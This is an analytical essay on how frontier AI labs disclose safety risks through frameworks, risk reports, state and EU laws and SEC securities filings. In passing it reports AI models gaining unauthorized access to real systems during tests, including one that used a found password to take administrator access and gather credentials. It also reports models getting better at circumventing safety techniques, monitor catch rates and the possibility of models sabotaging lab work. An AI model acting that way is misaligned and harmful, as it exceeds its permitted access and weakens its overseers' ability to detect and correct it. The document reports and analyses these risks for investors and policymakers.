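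Staff then run evaluations, trying to draw out everything the model can do. If the model reaches High, OpenAI has to put safeguards in place before release. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report and the protections in a Safeguards Report. The advisory group then makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI planned to publish both reports with each new model, according to The Decoder.

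In September 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It described Astra as the first model to find weaknesses in real software and combine them into attacks on its own. *Two Labs Crossed the Same Line and Gated the Same Half* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the advanced capability to chosen partners and said it had slowed development.

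A customer could see from this that crossing a threshold had led to a decision. But nobody outside OpenAI could have predicted the decision, because the safeguards only have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how much assurance the safeguards must provide. A loan agreement that required the borrower to keep "sufficient" cash would have the same weakness.

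### What an investor can learn from three frameworks

An investor needs to know where the limit is, who decides what happens when it is reached, when the next report is due and how the company can change the rules. The table compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on these points. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The Google DeepMind framework compared here is version 3.0, the one METR examined.

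| | Anthropic (version 3.4) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for biological weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add to expected harm at a severe scale |
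| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Internal governance bodies |
| Next report | Within three to six months | With the next model | No fixed calendar |
| Changes to the policy | The board approves them, and Anthropic logs them publicly | Leadership approves them after the advisory group's review | Google reviews the framework at least once a year |

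None of the three thresholds quantifies the amount of help, so two honest reviewers could disagree about what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". OpenAI's has the firmest baseline because it compares a model with the tools of 2021, much as economists compare prices with those of a base year. Without a fixed baseline, a lab could compare each model only with the previous one and find a small increase every time.

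Anthropic has tried harder to quantify a different danger, AI that automates AI research. A model crosses the threshold for this if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress runs at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate squares the yearly gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the overall gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. A year at double the rate would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

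Even this is hard to apply, because somebody has to estimate how fast progress would otherwise have been. Anthropic revised the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's record of changes says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

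Labs find it easier to be definite about people and dates. Anthropic is the clearest of the three on both, although one of its two decision-makers is the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose much of the danger anyway. The trust's five trustees elect some of the directors and have no financial stake in the shares they vote. Requiring this extra approval is sensible because commercial pressure is likely to be strongest in that situation.

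An investor also has to find the right document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the three categories in the older framework. Comparisons between companies also go out of date quickly. METR listed Anthropic among eight companies with conditions for halting development, and within three months Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that METR had read.

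### Results and effort

A lab publishes a system card with each new model, describing what its tests found and which safeguards it has added. The card mostly reports results, but it covers one model around the day of its release. A risk report covers all of a lab's important models together. Anthropic's policy requires the company to describe in its risk reports the dangers it considered, the evidence on what each model can do and how it behaves, and how well the safeguards work. The company then has to assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

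The most useful part of each risk report for an investor is the review of what has happened since the last one. It must cover notable changes in safeguards, decisions to use powerful models internally, and any safety goals that Anthropic missed. Anthropic may remove sensitive passages but must disclose each removal, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

Those goals come from a separate public plan, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and some of them measure effort. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) announced on April 2 that it had achieved two of the goals by launching a set of ambitious research projects and completing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. An investor can confirm both without knowing whether anyone is safer. Another goal is much better in this respect. Anthropic wants its own testers to find more ways around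 its safeguards than all the outsiders in its bug bounty program, which pays people for reporting such flaws. It could publish the two counts every quarter.

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) covers a wider subject. In it, Anthropic assesses itself against five aims, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone. The company plans to publish such a report every year. In the foreword, president Daniela Amodei promises "concrete proof of our progress" and gives several examples with numbers. Security teams used Claude, Anthropic's model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. Dashboards that Claude built from clinic registers in Burkina Faso revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases.

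These results come mainly from using the product, and they don't measure its benefit. Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, so an investor would also want to know how many were fixed. The 25,000 cases show how large the outbreak was, but not how many patients did better because of the dashboard. A full account would also report harms, such as the number of attacks in which criminals used Claude.

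Anthropic is legally required to report on its purpose. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires such a company to send its shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must contain the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or measure itself against an outside standard unless its charter or bylaws require it. It also doesn't have to file the annual public documents that the IRS requires of nonprofits, as Willison (2026) pointed out.

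An annual public report therefore goes beyond the legal minimum. Its weakness is that the board sets the objectives, picks the measures and grades the result. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Spirit Airlines' lenders would have learned much less from its cash balance if the airline could have chosen its own definition of cash.

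### What lawmakers require labs to publish

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, made the voluntary framework a legal duty. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that includes its capability thresholds. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

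That ban gives safety reports some of the legal weight of financial ones. But without minimum standards for how precise a threshold must be, requiring labs to follow their own frameworks gives cautious lawyers a reason to make those frameworks vaguer. A lab that promises to act at a stated score can break the law by failing to act, whereas it is hard to prove that a promise of "appropriate" safeguards was broken.

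New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it uses the same revenue threshold, so a lab that already complies in California should have little new to write. The bigger difference is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which labs can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has the most demanding rule on thresholds. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, according to METR's excerpts from the code. Anyone reading a signatory's framework could see how far the model was from the next tier. However, companies send the full framework and the report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They have to publish only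 summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

California's law has a similar gap. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. This is the only regular report the law requires that doesn't depend on a model release, and investors can't read it.

### Release dates and calendar dates

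Publishing a safety report with each release gives customers the information when they are deciding whether to use the model, and it builds on the system cards that labs are already used to producing. If the law also forbids a release without one, the lab has a strong reason to finish the report.

That pressure can also make the report worse. Releases are rushed and complicated, and when a document is the last thing holding one up, staff will finish it on time at the expense of quality. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. More seriously, some of the most dangerous models may not be on sale. Suppose a lab starts using a new model for its own research in February and releases it in August. A report triggered by the release would leave outsiders uninformed for six months, during which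 the model could sabotage the lab's work or a thief could steal it. The lab would not have to report at all on a model it never released.

A fixed calendar avoids both problems, but it can also cause a rush. Anthropic's first framework called for evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It moved to a six-month interval, saying the shorter one led to rushed, lower-quality testing. The delay was trivial, but the disclosure is a good example for other labs because Anthropic reported breaches of its own rules.

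Reporting on a fixed schedule also leaves gaps. Anthropic's risk reports can appear six months apart, and each can describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. A model that Anthropic starts using internally the day after that cutoff misses the first report and may not appear until the second, about seven months later. Anthropic's rules limit this delay by requiring it to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analyzed. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that decision, so outsiders depend on its judgment.

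Even a 30-day reporting lag can matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the August 2026 risk report, which covered events up to July 15. Mowshowitz wrote that this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. Reports issued on a fixed schedule use evidence about older models to judge newer ones, which is reasonable only while progress is gradual and the safeguards are strong enough for models somewhat more capable than the lab has today.

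Labs should therefore do both. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a system card for every release or major new capability and a risk report at least every six months. For investors, a quarterly report would be better. It would cover internal models and come out on the same day as the accounts. It could be short, with the indicators, any changes to the rules and any missed goals, and leave the long analysis to the six-monthly report so that the quarterly deadline doesn't leave too little time for careful testing.

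### When a lab changes its promises

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the best-known promise in its framework. The previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its rivals did.

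Version 3.0 replaced this with promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no rival will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match their safety measures and delay until it can. Anthropic has not promised to stop in a close race against careless rivals, the situation most people worry about, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

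Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. It argues that the public's risk depends on all developers, so if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful lab will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI had reserved a similar freedom in 2025. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk does not rise.

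In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI, an AI governance research group, cautiously took the other side in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments the company won't follow. It added that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic and its rivals behave.

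GovAI's argument is sound as advice about what to promise next, because an investor who relies on a promise that the company would break under pressure is worse off than one who knows there is no promise. But the argument doesn't help people who had already taken a job or signed a contract because of the old wording. They needed to know exactly what had changed, when, and what difference it would make.

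Under accounting rules, a company that finds a material error in its past accounts must restate them. A listed American company must also warn investors within four business days of concluding that they can no longer rely on the old figures. If a company changes its accounting method, it must explain why the new one is better, and it normally recalculates earlier years to match. Readers can then tell whether profit rose because the business improved or because the method changed.

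A lab could keep a similar dated record of every change to its framework. Each entry would show the old and new wording side by side, who approved the change, the reason for it, and whether it made the rule stricter or looser. It should also list any past or pending decisions that would differ under the other version. For the next two reports, the lab could assess its models under both the old and new rules.

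Anthropic already does part of this. It has revised the policy eight times since 2023, including five times in 2026, and logs every revision. But the entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is one of the shortest. It has two sentences and describes the version as a "comprehensive rewrite" that Anthropic explains elsewhere, while the much smaller July update gets five numbered explanations. Anthropic posted marked-up comparisons for the next three revisions after version 3.0, but not for version 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, which is a good reason to state the effect in plain words.

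Stating the effect of a rule change would matter most when a lab makes the change shortly before the rule would apply. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to keep its more dangerous models from being stolen, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Anthropic said that the dangers came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but an outsider would still want to know whether Anthropic could have met the standard as it was before the change.

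The February rewrite raises a similar question. Two weeks before it, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not cross the old threshold for automated AI research, but that it was getting harder to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic published a report on that risk anyway, so there is no sign that it was avoiding the work. But readers had to piece this together from separate entries.

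Changes to a rating scale need the same care. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That rating described the risk remaining after safeguards, whereas the High threshold in the 2025 framework describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Investors therefore can't directly compare a "medium" model from 2024 with a "High" one from 2025. OpenAI could have allowed the comparison by rating its older models on the new scale.

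### A training delay as evidence

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

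Actions that require a sacrifice can be more credible than words. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence showed that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is worthwhile only for those who have that quality. Suppose any lab that delays loses 30 points but gains 15 from a reputation for caution. A careful lab also values the safety improvements at 20, so it gains 20 + 15 − 30 = 5 by delaying. A careless lab values them at 5 and would lose 10, so it doesn't delay, and outsiders can tell the two apart. If the loss from delaying is only 10, the careless lab gains 5 + 15 − 10 = 10 and delays too, so outsiders can't tell which lab is careful.

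The size of the setback therefore matters, and views of it differ widely. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled the effect on AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) put the median delay in dangerous capabilities at only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its other research.

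Both could be right, because they concern different things. A company can lose sales and customers when a product is late, even if dangerous capabilities arrive at almost the same time. The forecast is strong evidence that outsiders shouldn't count the delay as six extra weeks to prepare, but only weak evidence that it did Anthropic little commercial harm. The length of a delay is also a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve AI capabilities. The group estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later.

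Reputation also mattered more than usual that month because Anthropic had planned its stock market listing for November. A delay is hard for outsiders to confirm, since a training run that hasn't started looks the same whether the company is being careful or is short of chips.

Still, the delay is better evidence than a statement of values, and it somewhat supports GovAI's view that a lab can act with restraint after giving up a rigid promise. But nobody could have predicted the delay from the framework, because none of its rules required it. Lenders prefer a covenant to a borrower's good record partly because the covenant still applies when the borrower is under pressure.

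Anthropic delayed the run mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy the model. The best test of the delay is whether both improved. Before training starts in January, Anthropic could publish the standard it had not met in November, the evidence that it now meets that standard, and the name of the person who decided that it does.

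## Writing AI risk into securities filings

Before a lab can sell shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus on Form S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The prospectus must include risk factors, which warn investors of what could harm the company. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft, and the prospectus became public on October 26.

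Risk factors share some of the features that make financial statements useful. Readers know where to find them, companies have to update them on a schedule, and investors can sue over a misleading one. But fear of lawsuits leads companies to write so many warnings that readers struggle to find the important ones.

### From two or three pages to ninety-four

The SEC first asked for risk factors in the 1960s, from companies with especially speculative shares. For the next four decades, these warnings appeared mainly in prospectuses, so after a company sold securities, investors might not see its warnings again for years. In 2005, the SEC extended the requirement to annual reports, which companies file on Form 10-K, and told companies to include any material changes in their quarterly reports. Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, was one of the five commissioners who made that change, as Labaton's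 *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes Seem Certain and Are Certainly Troubling* notes. In February 2026, he recalled that regulators had expected "two or three pages", according to Foley's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026).

In 2020 the SEC tried to curb long risk sections in companies' filings. It asked for "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones, and told companies to group risks under headings and put generic ones at the end. A company whose risk section runs past 15 pages must also provide a summary of no more than two pages. Many companies found it easier to write the summary than to cut the section. Atkins complained that they chose "to keep their lengthy disclosures and add a summary on top of it", according to Global Relay.

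### Why companies warn about everything

Suppose a listed lab forecasts revenue of $80 billion for next year but earns only $60 billion because a safety incident drives customers away. Shareholders sue, saying the forecast misled them. Under the safe harbor in a 1995 law, a company is generally not liable for a forecast accompanied by "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the result different. Judges had already developed a similar rule, the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. If the lab had warned that a safety incident could drive customers away, the court would probably dismiss the case.

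The lab's lawyers cannot know in advance which warning they will need. Suppose adding a warning costs $2,000 in legal time, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that leaving it out will lose a $100 million lawsuit. The expected loss from leaving it out is $100 million / 10,000 = $10,000, so the lawyers add it. They can repeat this calculation for hundreds of unlikely events, and it doesn't include the time readers spend on the warnings.

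A company is under even more pressure to disclose risks in its first prospectus. The 1995 safe harbor does not cover forecasts in an initial public offering, so the company has to rely on the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The Securities Act of 1933 also lets buyers sue the company if the prospectus omits a material fact that the rules required, even if the company acted in good faith.

Fear of lawsuits can improve warnings as well as pad them. Karen Nelson and Adam Pritchard, in *Carrot or Stick?* (2016), found that before the 2005 rule, companies at greater risk of being sued gave more warnings, updated them more from year to year, and wrote them more readably. Courts sometimes reject boilerplate as too vague to protect a company. But a lawyer can satisfy a court with a warning that names the right danger, while an investor also needs to know how large the danger is and whether it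 has already occurred.

### When a warning about the future hides the past

In March 2018, Google's staff discovered that a fault in Google+, the company's social network, had let outside developers see private profile data for about three years. Google fixed the fault but did not disclose it, after an internal memo warned that disclosure would probably attract regulators. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors in its annual report that privacy failures could harm it. In its quarterly reports that April and July, Alphabet said its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the fault in October.

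Shareholders sued, and a trial judge dismissed the case. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived part of it. The court reasoned that a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. This applied even though Google had repaired the fault before filing, because the damage to its reputation was still to come. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing.

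Facebook's annual report for 2016 similarly warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data. Facebook had learned in 2015 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained such data. In 2023, the Ninth Circuit let the shareholders' claim over this warning go ahead. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business when it filed the report, so the warning of harm to the business was still accurate. The court answered that presenting the misuse itself as hypothetical could still mislead investors about the danger. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024, then dismissed it without deciding the case.

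Both rulings concerned whether the shareholders' complaints could proceed, so neither established that a company had deceived anyone. Other courts may also disagree. In a 2015 case about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit thought a reasonable investor would infer little about a company's present safety from a warning about future harm. But Anthropic and OpenAI are based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's approach applies. If a lab there warned that its agents "could" break into outside systems when it knew they already had, it would be taking a serious legal risk.

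A lab may face less legal risk if it leaves AI risk out of its filings altogether. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the SEC's main antifraud rule, only over omissions that make a statement misleading. The stricter law on prospectuses closes much of this gap when a company first sells shares, but the gap returns in later annual and quarterly reports.

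### What researchers found in thousands of filings

Investors seem to respond to risk disclosures. In *Textual Risk Disclosures and Investors' Risk Perceptions* (2013), Todd Kravet and Volkan Muslu examined about 28,000 annual reports from 1994 to 2007. They counted the sentences containing words such as "may", "could" and "risk", and measured how each company's count changed from the year before. When the count rose, the filing tended to be followed by larger swings in the share price, heavier trading and a wider spread in analysts' forecasts. The relationship was weaker when a company's disclosures departed from those of its industry, which they took as some support for critics who consider individual companies' warnings boilerplate.

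John Campbell and colleagues took a more favorable view of risk disclosures in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014). They studied the risk sections that companies wrote after the 2005 rule, in filings up to 2008, and used keyword lists to sort the warnings into types, such as financial, legal and tax risks. Companies facing more risk wrote more, and they gave more space to the types of risk they faced. More disclosure was also associated with a narrower gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell the shares. That gap widens when traders fear that the other side knows more, so a narrower one suggests that the warnings were informative.

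The two papers' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Kravet and Muslu searched whole reports, mostly from years before the SEC required a risk section, for general words, while Campbell and colleagues looked at what the required sections were about. Neither paper shows that a reader could tell which warning would come true.

Specific wording seems to help. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu used software to count the names of people, places and organizations, dates, times, percentages and sums of money in risk sections. They divided this count by the number of words, so a 10,000-word section with 300 such items has a specificity of 3%. The market reacted more strongly to filings with higher specificity, and analysts were better at assessing those companies' underlying risk. Companies that write precisely may be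 easier to analyze for other reasons, which the researchers could control for only in part.

*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, reports the largest figures. It compares American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with their own earlier ones. An investor who bought shares in companies that barely changed their reports and bet against those that changed them a lot would have earned roughly 0.3% to 0.6% a month, after adjustment for the usual market influences. The same strategy based on changes in the risk factor section would have earned up to 1.88% a month, or more than 22% a year.

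Most of the changes were bad news, and prices did not react when the reports came out. In the paper's example, the medical device maker Baxter added language about regulators and its infusion pumps to its annual report of February 2010. Its shares fell only that spring, after news of a regulatory crackdown and then a recall. The 1.88% monthly return is the best result among many versions of the strategy, before trading costs, and investors have had years to copy it. Even so, changes in warnings deserved more attention than investors gave them.

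This is consistent with Kravet and Muslu, who found heavier trading and larger price swings around filings but did not find that prices settled at the correct level. Across these studies, warnings have some value to investors, especially when they are specific or have changed. Boilerplate is of little use to readers when every company in an industry uses the same wording, or when one company repeats it so often that readers stop checking it.

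Counting changed words can miss changes that matter for AI safety. One measure in *Lazy Prices* divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in both together. "Our safeguards may be circumvented" and "our safeguards have been circumvented" share three of seven distinct words, so their similarity is 3/7, or about 43%. But in a long risk section, "may", "be", "have" and "been" all appear many times, so the same edit would leave the score at 100%. An investor should therefore look for places where "may be" has become "have been", however few words have changed.

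### What Anthropic told prospective shareholders

Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, and 15,600 for Meta when it went public as Facebook. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) puts the whole filing at about 240,000 words, so the risk factors make up 29% of it. At 240 words a minute, they take almost five hours to read. Companies now write longer risk sections, so the length alone doesn't mean that Anthropic is four and a half times as risky, or as honest, as Facebook was.

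A reader can sort the statements into warnings about what could happen, facts about what has happened, and figures that can be compared over time. The table does this for some of the safety subjects, and its last column suggests figures that would show whether each problem is growing.

| Subject | Warning | Fact | Useful figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People may get around the safeguards again | People have got around them | Confirmed bypasses per quarter, by severity |
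| Autonomous models | They could take harmful actions at scale without human intervention | Four models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests | Incidents per million hours of agent use |
| Oversight | Anthropic may become less able to measure its models' alignment | Models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques | Share of planted violations that monitors catch |
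| Research and code | Misaligned models could undermine the work | Models write a "large and growing share" of the code | Percentage written by models, and how much of it people review |

Anthropic distinguishes the first two kinds fairly well. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Mills describes one break-in, in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, gathered more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. An investor who reads this knows that the danger is real, which the shareholders of Alphabet and Facebook said they had not known.

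The safety warnings are less specific than the financial warnings. Mills reports $750 billion in computing commitments. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a failure to pay could trigger defaults on others. Shareholders can compare that sum with Anthropic's revenue and cash. The growing share of code that models write could also be measured, but Anthropic gives no figure for it in the passage Nolan quotes. The number of models that got into real systems is not enough to calculate an incident rate, which would also require the number of incidents and the amount of agent use.

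The other prospectus from a company with a frontier lab is SpaceX's, since SpaceX now owns xAI. A post on Hacker News, a technology forum, quotes a passage that appears to come from it. The passage names the "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and warns that they carry heightened risks, including potential nonconsensual imagery. Naming the features helps investors track what happens to them. As in Anthropic's case, the passage gives no figures on how often the harm occurs.

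### Candor without a commitment

Mills calls the prospectus "an unusually candid warning" about building a business on technology that may become harder to control. That description is defensible, because few companies selling shares volunteer that they may lose some of their ability to measure whether the product is safe. Frankness can also create legal risk. As Chakravorti noted, Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation".

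However, Anthropic had little choice about some of that candor. It had already announced the break-ins, and after the Alphabet and Facebook rulings, describing them as hypothetical would have been reckless. Repeating the disclosure in the prospectus mainly put it where investors would look and could sue over errors.

Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem, and played down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The passage ABC News quotes does use the passive voice. In it, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks. A reader can't tell from this wording whether Anthropic's managers think the concerns are justified.

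Disclosing a danger as a risk factor also does not commit a company to reducing it. Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures, but that warning does not oblige it to slow down if they do. The warning may protect the company, since shareholders will find it harder to complain about a danger they read about before buying.

Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic delayed its next training run, a step the prospectus had not helped investors anticipate.

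Under the Supreme Court's test, materiality depends on both the likelihood and the size of a risk. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan, so it is hard to justify leaving that risk out of a prospectus. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) would leave it out. In *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, they argued that runaway superintelligence has no place in corporate filings, and that disclosure should cover what AI does to a company's operations, customers and earnings.

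Strauss and O'Reilly still have a point that a warning about human extinction doesn't help investors choose between shares in Anthropic and shares in an airline, because extinction would wipe out every investment. Investors can use information about smaller failures that could lead to a catastrophe, such as break-ins and missed detections, because these differ between labs and affect a company before then.

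### One risk factor, rewritten

A typical vague warning might read as follows:

> Our safeguards may fail to prevent our AI agents from taking unauthorized actions, which could harm our reputation and business.

Any lab could have written it in any year. An imaginary lab could replace it with this, using invented figures:

> From July 1 to September 30, 2026, we detected 12 cases in which an agent changed, copied or deleted data on a system that its user had not given it access to, up from seven in the previous quarter. Two cases affected customers, and we paid them $3 million. In drills, our monitors caught 70% of planted violations, so we probably missed some cases. Ruth Keller, our chief security officer, is responsible for raising that rate to 90% by March 31, 2027. If we miss that target, we will stop selling unsupervised agents until we meet it, which could reduce our revenue by up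 to 8%.

The first version has no specific items by Hope, Hu and Lu's measure, and the second has about eight in 105 words, or 7.6%. The measure would not count the 12 cases, though, because a bare number is not a date, a percentage or a sum of money. A company could also raise its score by adding irrelevant names and dates. The second version is useful because a reader can check in April 2027 whether Keller met the target.

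A careful lawyer would object that plaintiffs could attack the figures, and that safe harbors for forecasts do not protect statements about the past. The promise to stop selling could mislead investors if the lab did not intend to keep it. SEC staff also tend to discourage companies from softening their risk factors by describing what they are doing about the problem.

The figures are worth the legal risk if the lab has good records, because an investor who has read about 12 cases can hardly claim that the lab hid them. The SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules offer a model for disclosing the rest. They require a separate section of the annual report on how the company manages cyber risks and which managers are responsible. Strauss and O'Reilly propose a similar section for AI, covering governance, controls and dependence on important suppliers. The lab could put the 12 cases and the catch rate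 in its risk factors, and Keller's target in the AI section.

### Guidance for companies that use AI

Most companies with AI risks to disclose are businesses such as banks, hospitals and retailers that rely on a few labs' models. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society organizations, has drafted recommendations for them. Its *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI* explains that the recommendations should help a company in any industry identify the material effects, risks and opportunities of AI and disclose them in its financial and public reports. It argues that investors need to know how these appear in a company's operations, products and supply chain, who oversees them, and how the company's strategy compares with its competitors'.

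The group wants companies to apply the sustainability reporting standards they already use, with better guidance on AI, rather than adopt a new standard. This is sensible for a bank, which would otherwise have another set of forms to complete. Companies can use the draft alongside the group's earlier framework, which describes good management of AI risk. The disclosures could also help the labs' investors. If thousands of companies disclosed which models they depended on, an outsider could estimate how far a failure at one lab would spread.

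A guide written for all industries is unlikely to be precise enough for a lab. It cannot replace shared definitions of an agent incident or a monitor's catch rate. Its recommendations are also voluntary, so a company with bad news can ignore them.

The Partnership on AI treats system cards and incident reports as separate from securities filings and meant for other audiences. Labs should not separate them too far, because investors can learn a lot from comparing them with the filings. If a lab's system card has a worrying test result that its risk factors leave out, either the lab thinks the result is immaterial or its lawyers and researchers are not talking to each other. SEC staff made a similar comparison in a 2021 sample letter about climate change, when they asked companies why their sustainability reports contained more than their filings.

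### What the SEC may change

Atkins wants shorter risk sections. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* describes his February speech, in which he asked whether the main purpose of these sections was to convey what keeps managers up at night or to establish a legal defense. He suggested that companies or the SEC could publish a separate list of risks common to most businesses, such as natural disasters. He also suggested a new safe harbor, under which companies would not be liable for failing to disclose the effects of "publicized events that are reasonably likely to affect most companies", as quoted in Corporate Compliance Insights' *SEC Risk Disclosure Rule Changes*.

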